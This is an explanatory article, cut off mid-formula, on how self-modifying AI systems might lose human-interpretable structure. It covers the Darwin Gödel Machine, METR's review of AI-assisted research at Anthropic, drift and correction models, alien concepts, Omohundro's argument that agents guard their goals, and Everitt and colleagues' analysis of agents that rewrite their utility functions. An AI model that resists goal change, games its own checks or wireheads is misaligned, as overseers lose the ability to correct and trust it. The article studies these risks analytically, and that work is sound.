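# Loss of human-interpretable structure in self-modifying AI systems

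## Self-modifying AI and what human-interpretable structure means

An AI system modifies itself when it changes its own code, prompts, memory or learned parameters, or the successor that replaces it. Researchers have discussed such systems in theory since the 1960s. Working examples built on language models are recent, and most rewrite only a small part of themselves.

Human-interpretable structure is organisation in a system's goals, internal workings or outputs that people can describe in their own concepts and use to predict the system. A thermostat has a great deal of it, because anyone who knows the set temperature and understands that a sensor closes a switch can predict what the heating will do on a cold morning. Both description and prediction are necessary, so an appealing explanation that predicts nothing would not qualify, nor would a statistical forecast that nobody could connect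 to what the system is doing.

Suppose an AI system modifies itself many times, with each new version making the next change. After enough changes, people might be unable to relate its goals, workings or results to anything people knew or intended at the start. Some researchers think this is likely. Others think a capable agent would protect its goals from change, or that machine concepts will stay close enough to human ones for people to learn them.

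### Weights, activations and representations

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long series of multiplications and additions. It converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the learned numbers that determine what the network computes, and a large model has billions of them. A training program sets the weights, rather than an engineer writing them by hand. It adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs come closer to the training data or earn a higher reward. Developers then usually freeze the weights, so the model uses the same ones for every user and every question.

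Activations are the numbers the network produces internally while processing an input, and they change with each input. The weights are like the strings and hammers of a piano, and the activations are like the vibrations when someone plays a particular piece.

Raw weights and activations mean little to a person reading them, so researchers look for representations, which are patterns in the activations that reliably track some distinction and affect what the model does. For example, one combination of activations might be high whenever the input is French and low whenever it is English, which would show tracking. If researchers then artificially raise that combination while the model processes an English sentence, and the model continues in French, they have also shown that the pattern affects the output. A pattern that passed only the tracking test might be a by-product with no such effect.

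A model by itself only produces text. The software around it (prompts, tools, memory, control code) turns it into an agent, a program that can take a series of actions towards a task. This software is called the scaffold, or the harness in some papers. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is called a chain of thought.

### Four forms of self-modification

In the mildest form of self-modification, an agent changes only its prompts and memory, by rewriting its own instructions or keeping notes for later tasks. A person can compare the old and new text and read every change. The effect on the model's behaviour is harder to predict, since the same instruction can help one model and hinder another.

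An agent may also edit its scaffold code, for example to add a search tool or a rule for retrying failed attempts. Programmers can read the old and new versions, run them on the same task, and trace which line made the difference. This takes more skill and time than reading a prompt, and it takes longer as the code grows.

Changes to a system's weights are especially hard to interpret. A system can generate its own training data or play games against itself, and a training program then adjusts the weights based on the results. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the exact size of every change but not its meaning. People can still read the training data, the training program, and the test scores from before and after the change. Programs that mastered Go and chess by self-play in 2017 are a well-known example. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that the programs'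 learning algorithm stayed fixed and human-designed even as their play became superhuman.

An AI system that trains a successor can change everything at once. It may write the training code, select or produce the data, and run the experiments that settle the design. The new model can have more weights in a different arrangement. In that case, no weight in the old model corresponds to any weight in the new one, so people can't subtract one set from the other to see what changed. They can still read the training code and experiment logs, sample the data, and compare how the two models behave.

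These forms of self-modification combine in practice. An agent with write access to its own code can normally edit its prompts too, and an agent that edits training code would change the weights of any model later trained with it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest worked example of an agent rewriting its scaffold. The system starts with a single, deliberately simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. It keeps an archive of all earlier versions, from which it picks parents for new ones. At the start, the archive holds only the first agent. Each iteration then follows the same steps.

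1. The procedure draws a parent from the archive at random. The odds rise with an agent's benchmark score and fall with the number of working children it already has, so a strong agent that has had few offspring is a likely pick. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance, including the weak ones.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes one feature to add.
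3. The parent receives that proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code. The result is a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts benchmark tasks. Because full tests are expensive, it starts with 10 tasks that check whether it can still edit code at all, and agents that look strong go on to more.
5. If the new agent compiles and can still edit a codebase, it enters the archive. Otherwise the procedure discards it.

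In the last step, a new agent can be kept even if it does not beat its parent. Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep mediocre versions because an odd feature that brings no gain now may make a later improvement possible, while a search that always builds on the current best can get stuck. The archive grows into a family tree in which each agent has a lineage, made up of its ancestors and the changes made at each step.

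The procedure ran for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. On SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent must alter an existing code repository to meet a stated request, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two comparison runs did worse. In one, the original agent made all the modifications and never benefited from its own improvements. The other had no archive, so each new agent built on the most recent version. Both self-improvement and the archive therefore contributed to the gain. The scores themselves are dated because the agents ran on the models of the time (Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the SWE-bench runs).

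More important for interpretability, the underlying model was frozen. The same Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered both the first agent and the best one on SWE-bench, and the gain of thirty percentage points came entirely from the software around it: better editing tools, better handling of long inputs, and a step in which the agent reviews candidate solutions. Anyone who wanted to know what had changed could read the Python code. The weights, which nobody could read, were as opaque after 80 iterations as before. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether self-written code stays readable, but hardly any evidence about whether a model's internal concepts drift. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but they left that for later because of cost and complexity. They also warn that repeated self-modification could produce uninterpretable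 logic.

The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s that would rewrite itself only after finding a formal proof that the rewrite was beneficial. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a benchmark score, because in practice nobody can prove whether a given change to an AI system will help. A score shows only that the change did well on certain tasks, without the reason for it that a reader could in principle follow in a proof.

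The Darwin Gödel Machine also could not edit some of its own machinery. People wrote the rule for choosing parents and the mechanism that turns test logs into a proposal for the next edit. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues made that mechanism editable. A hyperagent is one editable program with two parts, a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that modifies both the task agent and itself. Zhang and colleagues made this change because the earlier design relied on a coincidence. Improving a program is a coding task, so an agent that got better at the coding benchmark also got better at improving itself, whereas learning to write better poetry would not have that effect. With the improvement procedure editable, the method worked on reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots as well as on code. The system also developed aids for its own later rounds of improvement,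 such as a persistent memory and a record of past performance. The models were still frozen and the evaluation fixed, and in the main experiments people still wrote the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### How far the laboratories have come

The form of self-modification that matters at AI companies is the training of successors, and by late 2026 AI systems do much of that work under human direction. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how the company divides the work between people and its Claude models. In engineering, people supply the goal and Claude can find the method. In research, Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at running a well-specified experiment. It is much worse at judging which goals are worth pursuing, and Anthropic regards this gap as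 what separates present AI from a system that could design its own successor.

An outside assessment followed on 5 November. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain too.

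Staff told METR that research advances mainly through people working with AI assistance. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarized the finding in a statement, saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

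Some larger estimates are less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model sped up their own work by around twelve times. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company. Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this implies each researcher's effective output at least doubled, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. Kwa adds that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

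The METR figure rests largely on tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and its baseline years may have been unusually slow. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Access to a successor model may be similarly restricted, so that only the engineers who train it can inspect it.

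METR's other conclusions point towards more automation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR updated its evaluations on 20 November and said that the capabilities that matter for AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

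Whether these cases count as self-modification is a matter of degree. When Claude writes code that helps train the next Claude, an AI system is changing its successor, but people chose the aim and can refuse the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine chose its own edits without human approval, but it could change only its scaffold. No publicly documented system has yet redesigned its own successor, including the weights, without human direction, so claims about what would happen after many rounds of such changes are extrapolations.

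### Goals, internal workings and outputs

An AI system can lose human-interpretable structure in its goals, its internal workings or its outputs, and losing it in one does not necessarily mean losing it in the others.

A system's goals are what it pursues. In theoretical work, a goal often takes the form of a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number representing how much an agent values it. Nobody can find such a rule written down inside a language model, so people infer its goals from its behavior. Goal drift is a gradual change in what a system pursues, over many modifications or long use. For example, a swimming club has drifted if it began by teaching village children and now, several committees later, exists to win medals. Anyone can still state the club's goal, so drift alone does not remove interpretable structure; that would take a goal nobody could state. An ontological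 crisis is the problem an agent faces when its goal is defined in terms of a world model that it has replaced. A chemist ordered to clear the phlogiston from a room faces this problem when he learns that phlogiston does not exist. He might ventilate the room, do nothing, or decide that the order was really about fire, and he cannot determine which to do from his new chemistry.

Internal workings are the computations between input and output. They can be hard to interpret even when a system's goal and output are easy to understand. An experienced baker, for example, can tell by touch when dough is ready but may be unable to explain how. Language models today are similar, since they produce readable English from weights that people understand only in part.

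Outputs are what the system delivers, such as a program, a proof, a design or another AI system. An output can be like a medicine that works for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years, with good evidence that it relieved pain, before anyone found out how. A chain of thought is hard to classify as either output or workings, because the model delivers it as text but people read it in the hope of learning how the model reached its answer.

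### Legibility and translatability

"Nobody can understand this" can be either of two complaints. One is about legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow a piece of code, reasoning or proof as it stands. A doctor's scrawled prescription has poor legibility, but it is for a common drug and dose, and anybody can read it once a pharmacist has typed it out.

The other complaint is about translatability, which is whether something can be restated in human concepts at all, however much effort that takes. Explaining the difference between scarlet and crimson to someone blind from birth raises this problem, and simpler wording would not solve it. He could learn that scarlet and crimson surfaces reflect different mixtures of wavelengths, and with an instrument he could even sort paint samples correctly. It is debatable whether he would then have grasped the distinction itself or only a working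 substitute for it, and the same debate arises over machine concepts. An alien concept, in this sense, is a distinction that a model uses and that cannot be adequately restated in human concepts.

Self-modification could damage legibility and leave translatability intact. Eighty rounds of edits may make a tidy program hard to follow, but each line is still Python, and a patient engineer or a better tool can work out what it does. The reverse is also possible, if a model writes a short, clean report that uses a familiar word for a distinction no human draws.

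Legibility and translatability also require different evidence. Researchers can measure legibility by timing readers or counting their mistakes. For translatability, one successful restatement shows that a concept can be translated, but a failed attempt may only mean that the translator was not good enough.

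## The case that repeated modification weakens the link to human origins

There are three arguments for expecting a self-modifying system to move away from human concepts and intentions. The selection argument is that a procedure that keeps changes based on measured performance will lose structure that only helped human readers. The accumulation argument is that small losses add up over many changes. The argument from alien concepts is that a model may use distinctions for which people have no concept. Each could hold without the others. A system could become very different from its first version and still be easy to describe, and a model that nobody has modified might already contain an alien concept.

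### Selection for measured performance

Some fish that live in dark caves have no working eyes, though their ancestors could see. In the dark, a fish with damaged eyes breeds as well as one with good eyes, so the damage stays in the population. Eyes also use energy, so a blind fish may have an advantage.

Readable structure in a program may be in a similar position. Programmers choose clear names, write comments and divide a program into parts that match the parts of the problem, largely to help other programmers. A procedure that uses only the test score to select changes would not prevent the loss of all these features if the score stayed the same.

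A self-modifying system could lose its human-readable structure through neglect or because removing it improves performance. If the structure takes up no time or space that the system could use for the task, it decays only as fast as edits happen to damage it, and a little maintenance would preserve it. If it does take up such time or space, removing it raises the score, so the procedure favours versions without it. Anyone who wanted to keep the structure would then have to accept worse performance.

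The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps agents and chooses parents without checking whether a person can follow their programs, so readability may be neglected. Zhang and colleagues warn that the system could develop "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic", which would make it harder to oversee. They add that if a benchmark leaves out something people want, such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify the resulting misalignment from one generation to the next.

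Their own experiment gave little sign of this. The changes behind the best agents were ordinary engineering, such as viewing a file by line numbers, or replacing a single string where the first agent had rewritten the whole file. The run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, they solved 23.0% and 33.0%. Improvements that relied on a quirk specific to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably have failed on the other two models. However, all three models learned from human text and code, so a feature could suit all of them without being clear to a person.

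Readable code probably helps self-modifying agents too, because an agent has to read its own program to change it, and sensible names and comments help language models as well as people. The procedure discards agents that can no longer edit code, so it indirectly favours programs that the next agent can read. But a model can read in seconds a long, repetitive file that would take an engineer a week, so nothing forces it to keep the file short. Only measurements of code over many edits can settle how far models and people differ as readers.

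Zhang and colleagues also suggest that self-improvement could increase transparency if transparency were among the evaluation criteria. Including it would keep transparency from being neglected, provided that somebody can score it. A system could easily raise a crude score, such as the number of comments, without making its program any clearer.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) brings together several experiments on communication between artificial agents which suggest that readability can also be a disadvantage. Kottur and colleagues found that agents rewarded for cooperating could reach near-perfect performance with a code that people could hardly interpret. Lee, Cho and Kiela took agents that already communicated in human language and trained them on a reward unrelated to language. The messages stayed useful to the agents but drifted away from ordinary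 usage unless the researchers added constraints on grammar and meaning. When a channel is narrow or uses a lot of resources, training rewards messages that carry only what the partner needs.

The effect may extend beyond the agents' messages to their internal representations. Ohmer and colleagues found that agents in communication games came to represent more strongly the attributes their shared code distinguished, and that partners' representations grew more alike. Pierucci and colleagues infer that agents trained together for a long time could settle on internal distinctions that are efficient for coordination but foreign to people.

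The games were small and far simpler than a coding agent's tasks, and their agents trained jointly, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's. They still show that the pressure exists when training rewards only usefulness, and that an explicit constraint can counter it. The selection argument is therefore strongest where nobody imposes such a constraint.

### Accumulation of small changes

Suppose that each change to a system has a 0.99 probability of preserving some property, such as the agent recording every file it deletes. If the losses are independent and permanent, the property survives 100 changes with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The 0.99 is only illustrative, since nobody knows the real value, and the result depends heavily on it. With 0.999, the probability of survival would be about 0.90, and with 0.9 it would be about 3 in 100,000.

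The argument also depends on the losses being permanent. Suppose occasional checks give a missing property a 10% chance of returning at each change. In the long run, the property would be present about 91% of the time, however many changes the system went through.

Many properties are matters of degree, such as how closely a system's use of the word "safe" matches what its first developers meant. A second illustration handles these. Let x(t) be the system's distance from the original after t changes, measured along one line so that it can be positive or negative. Then let

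x(t+1) = x(t) − k(x(t) − b) + e(t)

Here e(t) is a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correction strength k is the share of the apparent deviation that each round removes. The measuring instrument has a bias b, so whoever does the correcting sees the system as on target when x equals b, although the true target is zero.

Without correction, k is zero and the errors add up, though they partly cancel because some are positive and some negative. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) grows by 1 with each change, so the standard deviation is the square root of the number of changes. It is 10 after 100 changes and 100 after 10,000.

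With k = 0.1, each round keeps nine tenths of the distance from b and adds a fresh error. The variance v stops growing when v = 0.81v + 1, which gives v of about 5.3 and a spread of about 2.3, whether the system goes through 10,000 changes or a million. Modest correction is therefore enough to stop drift permanently, but x settles around b. The table shows the system's state after 100 changes, starting from zero.

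| Correction | Instrument | Average x | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 | 10 |
| k = 0.01 | accurate (b = 0) | 0 | 6.6 |
| k = 0.1 | accurate (b = 0) | 0 | 2.3 |
| k = 0.1 | biased (b = 20) | 20 | 2.3 |
| k = 0.1 | drifting (b rises by 0.1 per change) | 9 | 2.3 |

In the fourth row, the correction probably takes the system further from the original than random drift would have. Repeatedly correcting a system against an inaccurate reference makes it consistent, but it also gives the system the reference's error.

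Selection would add a steady push to the random error, and this push wouldn't cancel out over repeated changes. Without correction, a push of 0.2 per change moves the system by 20 in 100 changes, twice the spread from random error. With correction at k = 0.1, the same push leaves the system 2 beyond b.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved a closely related result about model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. Their theory uses linear regression, a simple model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. In each round, the current model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the next model trains on the accepted items. The verifier judges items using its own estimate of the right answer, which they call its knowledge centre. They showed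 that, under a suitable procedure, the model's expected distance from that centre shrinks by a constant factor each round, apart from noise that vanishes as the amount of accepted data grows.

The verifier's knowledge centre corresponds to b. If it is slightly wrong, the model may improve at first, because filtering removes random error, and later stop improving or get worse as it absorbs the verifier's mistake. A stricter verifier only makes the model reach the same point sooner. Without a verifier, the model isn't pulled in any direction, so more data can limit random error, but nothing reverses the drift it causes.

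Experiments on small neural networks also tested the idea. An image generator was trained on 500 real handwritten digits, then retrained on its own output for 40 rounds. A second network, the verifier, judged how real each generated digit looked and kept the best tenth. The generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, its digits degraded badly, and with a weak verifier, the gains stopped early or reversed. In a test on news summaries with a small language model, filtered retraining improved the score, which then levelled off. Without filtering, the score stayed near its starting point for 15 rounds, so repetition alone did not ruin the model over that period. The experiments measured accuracy and realism, but a model could do well on both while becoming harder to understand.

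Some evidence suggests that language models have a restoring force of their own. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far several models' predictions of the next piece of text departed from those of GPT-4.1, their stand-in for behaviour that keeps to the goal. In one test, the model had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal tone while the user pressed it over eight turns to be chattier and add personal anecdotes. The departures fluctuated around a level that differed from model to model, although they are commonly expected to grow as a conversation gets longer.

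Dongre and colleagues then fitted a straight line relating the current departure to its change by the next turn. A downward slope suggests that large departures tend to shrink, and the point where the line crosses zero gives the level at which drift stops. Reminders of the goal lowered that level, for example from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. The slope alone is weak evidence, since an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one even if nothing is pulling the model back. The flat curves are more convincing, but they cover short conversations. The models' weights also stayed fixed and the original goal stayed in the conversation, so drift could not alter whatever was holding the models in place, as self-modification might.

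In a research agenda based on work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, Quintin Pope describes how this could happen. They consider AIs that collect and edit their successors' training data. They tentatively think this is riskier than having AIs improve training algorithms, because most of a model's behaviour comes from its data. Suppose a model that is slightly prejudiced against some group has to remove factually implausible texts from the training set. It removes a few too many favourable texts about that group. The next model learns from what remains, becomes a little more prejudiced, and removes more.

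This kind of feedback corresponds to a negative k in the equation. If each round enlarges the deviation by 5%, a deviation of 1 grows to about 130 after 100 changes. Pope applies the same reasoning to the meanings of words. A model that learns only from human text has to learn what people mean by the words they use. As models train increasingly on text they generated themselves, the meanings they learn may become less tied to human usage, and small errors in a concept could compound.

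The accumulation argument therefore holds only if correction is weak or the measuring instrument is biased or drifts. Self-modification might well cause both. Human review takes time, so each change gets less review as changes become more frequent. Reviewers can also correct only what they measure, so the correction strength k is zero for any property that no test covers, however strict the other tests are.

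The standard used to check a system is likely to drift when the checker comes from the same lineage. If each new version checks its successor, the standard changes along with the system. In the extreme case, a system judges itself entirely by its current state. The standard b then always equals the state x, so the correction term disappears and the system returns to an uncorrected random walk, even though it passes every check.

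None of this is inevitable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not change the benchmark, so it could not drift, though it was an incomplete measure. Pope's remedies include keeping a strong connection to human data and tying concepts to stable outside reference points. He cites an experiment in which a model kept almost all of its performance on earlier tasks while learning new ones, with only 1% of the earlier data mixed into its training. He also notes that when a system chooses which old examples to keep, its past choices influence its later ones, and the sample can become increasingly biased.

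### Alien concepts

The distance x is measured along a dimension that people have already named. Drift along a dimension they have no concept for would be harder to correct, because nobody would know to measure it.

Pierucci and colleagues describe this possibility using three sets. M contains all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. X is the rest of M, and its members are called xeno-representations. People might be able to find one of these inside a model, measure when it is active and see what it does, without being able to say what it distinguishes between.

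Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a similar distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write C_M for the machine's concepts and C_H for those that humans understand, so C_M minus C_H contains the machine concepts that people do not already have. Only some of these are alien concepts, C_A, which must both matter to the model's computation and resist translation. An unfamiliar concept that people could learn from a good explanation therefore doesn't count. If a model had 1,000 concepts, of which people already shared 700 and could learn another 250, C_M minus C_H would contain 300 concepts and C_A at most 50.

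X should match the smaller of these two sets, but that depends on what "adequately" means, and Pierucci and colleagues give no exact standard. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a program. A person would say that each involves an expectation that turns out to be wrong. The feature might respond to something more specific that this description only approximates. If the description let people predict when the feature responds nine times out of ten, it would be hard to say whether the feature belonged in H or X.

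Pierucci and colleagues accept that a model trained mostly on human writing should share many concepts with people, but they see no reason why it should share all of them. Theorems show that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. These theorems require properties such as continuity, but they do not require that a person be able to understand the function. Repeated self-modification could reduce the overlap between the model's concepts and people's if machine-made data gradually replaced human writing. However, some researchers believe that capable systems converge on similar representations whatever they learn from, in which case the overlap might not shrink.

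### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a formal argument, which compares the number of possible distinctions inside a model with the number of possible descriptions.

1. At any point in its computation a network is in some internal state, which is a list of activations. Call the set of all possible states Z.
2. A property divides Z into the states that have it and the states that lack it. Each property therefore corresponds to a subset of Z. "The input is French" would pick out one such subset.
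3. Every description that people can write is a finite string of symbols. All finite strings fit into a single numbered list, so there can be no more describable properties than there are whole numbers.
4. If Z is infinite, it has more subsets than there are whole numbers, by a theorem of Georg Cantor. Some properties must therefore have no finite description.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so Z is finite, and the strict conclusion fails. With N possible states there are 2^N properties, and anyone could in principle describe each one by marking every state yes or no. The difficulty is the length of such a list, which takes N binary digits. Simple counting shows that fewer than one property in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter than the full list. For 4,096 activations stored at 16 binary digits each, N is 2^65,536.

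The argument is valid, but it shows very little about trained models. Nearly all of these subsets are arbitrary collections of states, and a property can exist mathematically without a model using it. Pierucci and colleagues make this point themselves and treat the existence of xeno-representations as an open empirical question.

A model cannot use a property that has no finite description, because its weights compute every distinction it uses and the weights are a finite file. Given that file, "the states from which these weights make the next word 'no' more likely than not" is a complete and finite description, though a person may learn nothing from it. An alien concept would therefore have to be describable but still incomprehensible, and counting possible descriptions cannot show whether such concepts exist. The same counting argument applies to the temperature in a room. If temperature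 varies continuously, most sets of temperatures have no finite description, yet people can still understand a thermostat.

The version about length is more relevant, since a million-page description would be useless to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to think that models mostly avoid the worst cases. A model performs well on new inputs because it has picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. A model that relied on arbitrary subsets would fail on anything new. But a description much shorter than the full list could still be much too long for a person. Researchers would have to examine a model's actual concepts to find out how long their descriptions are.

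### Searching for alien concepts

When researchers look inside models, they keep finding familiar concepts, such as directions in the activations for refusal, sentiment, truth or grammatical number. This seems to count against the idea that models form alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues compare it to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations in such a vast universe. The equivalent puzzle for models is why the internal arrangements researchers find look so human if so many others are possible.

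They answer that existing methods mostly find what researchers built them to look for. A probe is a small program that learns to read a property from a model's activations, and researchers must first label examples with that property to train it. Other methods compare inputs that differ in a way the researcher has chosen. Some start with a plain-language description of a character trait and look for a matching direction in the activations. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers tend to count it as successful if people can name what it finds. These methods could therefore miss structure that people have no name for, so failing to find such structure doesn't show that it is absent.

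Ayonrinde and Jaburi support part of this from a different starting point. They give the example of the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler components without using human labels. A researcher who uses one still assumes that a model's features are directions in the activations and that only a few are active at a time, so the tool could miss a concept that takes another form. However, they conjecture that people can understand what matters in such systems, though they say they offer no argument for this.

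The reply does weaken the evidence against alien concepts, but it provides none in their favour. It could also become an excuse, because any number of failed searches would be compatible with the idea that researchers had used the wrong instrument. To avoid this, somebody has to say what a successful search would look like. Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for a candidate:

- Researchers can find the same internal structure again and again across a defined range of inputs.
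- Changing the structure changes what the model computes or does.
- Attempts to say what it means give weak or unstable answers, while the structure itself remains stable.

Researchers would start by searching the model for structures and ask what they mean only at the end. To meet the second criterion, a researcher might strengthen a candidate structure and check whether some measurable behaviour changes, then replace it with a neutral reference state and check whether the effect disappears. Pushing activations in almost any direction can disrupt a model, so the researcher has to compare the results with those of random changes of equal size. Pierucci and colleagues also want researchers to confirm the effect on fresh data, since anyone who tries enough structures and behaviours will find a striking match by chance.

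Researchers have used suitable tools for the first two criteria on familiar concepts. The third criterion is the weakest, because a failed translation may be the translator's fault. No experiment could permanently confirm that a candidate meets it, since someone might later find the right words, so "untranslated" would be a fairer term for such a structure. The structure would still matter for safety, because people have to supervise a system with the concepts they have at the time.

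The xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues catalogue are all hypothetical, and some would not qualify as alien. One is a feature that makes distant words in a text more likely to share a letter, which is odd but easy to state. Another makes unrelated inputs converge on the same region of the model's internal space, for no reason that anyone can identify. If researchers found a structure of the second kind, they could check whether earlier versions of the same system had it. If such structures became more common from version to version while the quality of the labelling stayed constant, that would be the first direct evidence that self-modification produces them.

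## The case that a self-modifying agent keeps its goals

A capable agent might choose the changes to its goals, whereas the accumulation argument treats them as errors that nobody chose. The agent would have to judge each change by the goals it has at that moment, and by that standard nearly every change of goal looks like a mistake. A father would refuse a pill that made him stop caring about his children, even if he believed it would leave him perfectly content, because he still cares about them when he decides.

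In the literature on this question, an agent "wants" an outcome if it picks actions that make the outcome more likely, whether or not it has feelings.

### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented the best-known version of the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) uses the example of an agent that loves books. A random mutation or an arsonist's suggestion might give it the goal of burning them. An agent that foresaw this would guard against the change, because its later self would destroy what it now values.

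Omohundro points out that a self-modification affects an agent's whole future. A better algorithm would benefit the agent forever, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But a subtle change to its goals would make it behave badly forever, as judged by its present goals. He concludes that such a system will want to understand itself in detail before it edits anything. Its goals may at first be buried in complicated code. Later versions will also modify themselves, so an agent that wants them to serve its present goals has a reason to write those goals down clearly.

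He expects the clear version to be a utility function, because inconsistent preferences lead an agent to waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and use up fuel without being better off by his own standards. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, but a self-improving system could find and remove them first.

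Omohundro allows three exceptions to the claim that an agent will preserve its utility function. The agent's goal might refer to the stored function itself, so that the agent satisfies the goal by changing the function. The agent might delete a part of the function that it never expects to use, to save space. It might also gain in a conflict from a change that its opponents can see. For example, a desire for revenge even when revenge harms the agent itself can deter attackers who would otherwise expect it to back down.

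*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses "drives" for tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, so it describes a default that designers could change.

The argument also allows a change of goal that comes with something useful. Suppose the book-loving agent can double its abilities only by accepting a successor that spends a tenth of its effort on magazines. Books would then get 1.8 times the effort they get now, so the agent should accept. If ten versions in a row accept similar bargains, each with a new distraction, the last version spends about 35% of its effort on books and the rest on things unrelated to them. The first agent would still have approved, because that 35% is more than 350 times its own total effort.

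### The theorem of Everitt and colleagues

Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They found that the argument depends on how an agent calculates the value of the future, and that it holds for only one of the three kinds of agent they considered.

At each step in the model, the agent picks an ordinary action, such as a chess move, and the utility function or policy it will use from the next step on. It can always keep its present one. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The value of a choice, Q, is the expected utility of the current step plus the value V of all later steps. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less. Let u and π be the present utility function and policy, and let u′ and π′ be the ones the choice would install.

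- **Hedonistic:** Q = E[u′ + γV(π)]. The agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- **Ignorant:** Q = E[u + γV(π)]. The agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts it as though its present policy will go on choosing the actions.
- **Realistic:** Q = E[u + γV(π′)]. The agent scores the future with its present utility function and takes into account that the new policy will choose the actions.

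Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The following numbers are invented to show how each kind of agent would respond. Each game is one step, worth 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent wins 60% of its games with its original utility function and 10% with the replacement. Submitting the command doesn't affect how well it plays the current game, only later ones.

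The discount weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so keeping the utility function forever is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to every agent. The hedonistic agent values the command at 1 × 10 = 10, because its future self will assign every game a utility of 1. The ignorant agent values it at 6, because it assumes that it will keep trying to win. The realistic agent counts 0.6 for the current game and 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 0.9 for the rest, a total of 1.5.

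| Agent | Keep the goal | Use the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | use it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | keep the goal |

Whichever agent uses the command, it is worth 1.5 by the original utility function. The general results follow the same pattern. Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can always do best by its own calculation if it gives itself a utility function that assigns everything the highest score. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving those scores. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage its own code or hardware by accident.

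For a realistic agent whose first policy π₁ is optimal, they prove that every later policy πₜ satisfies

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

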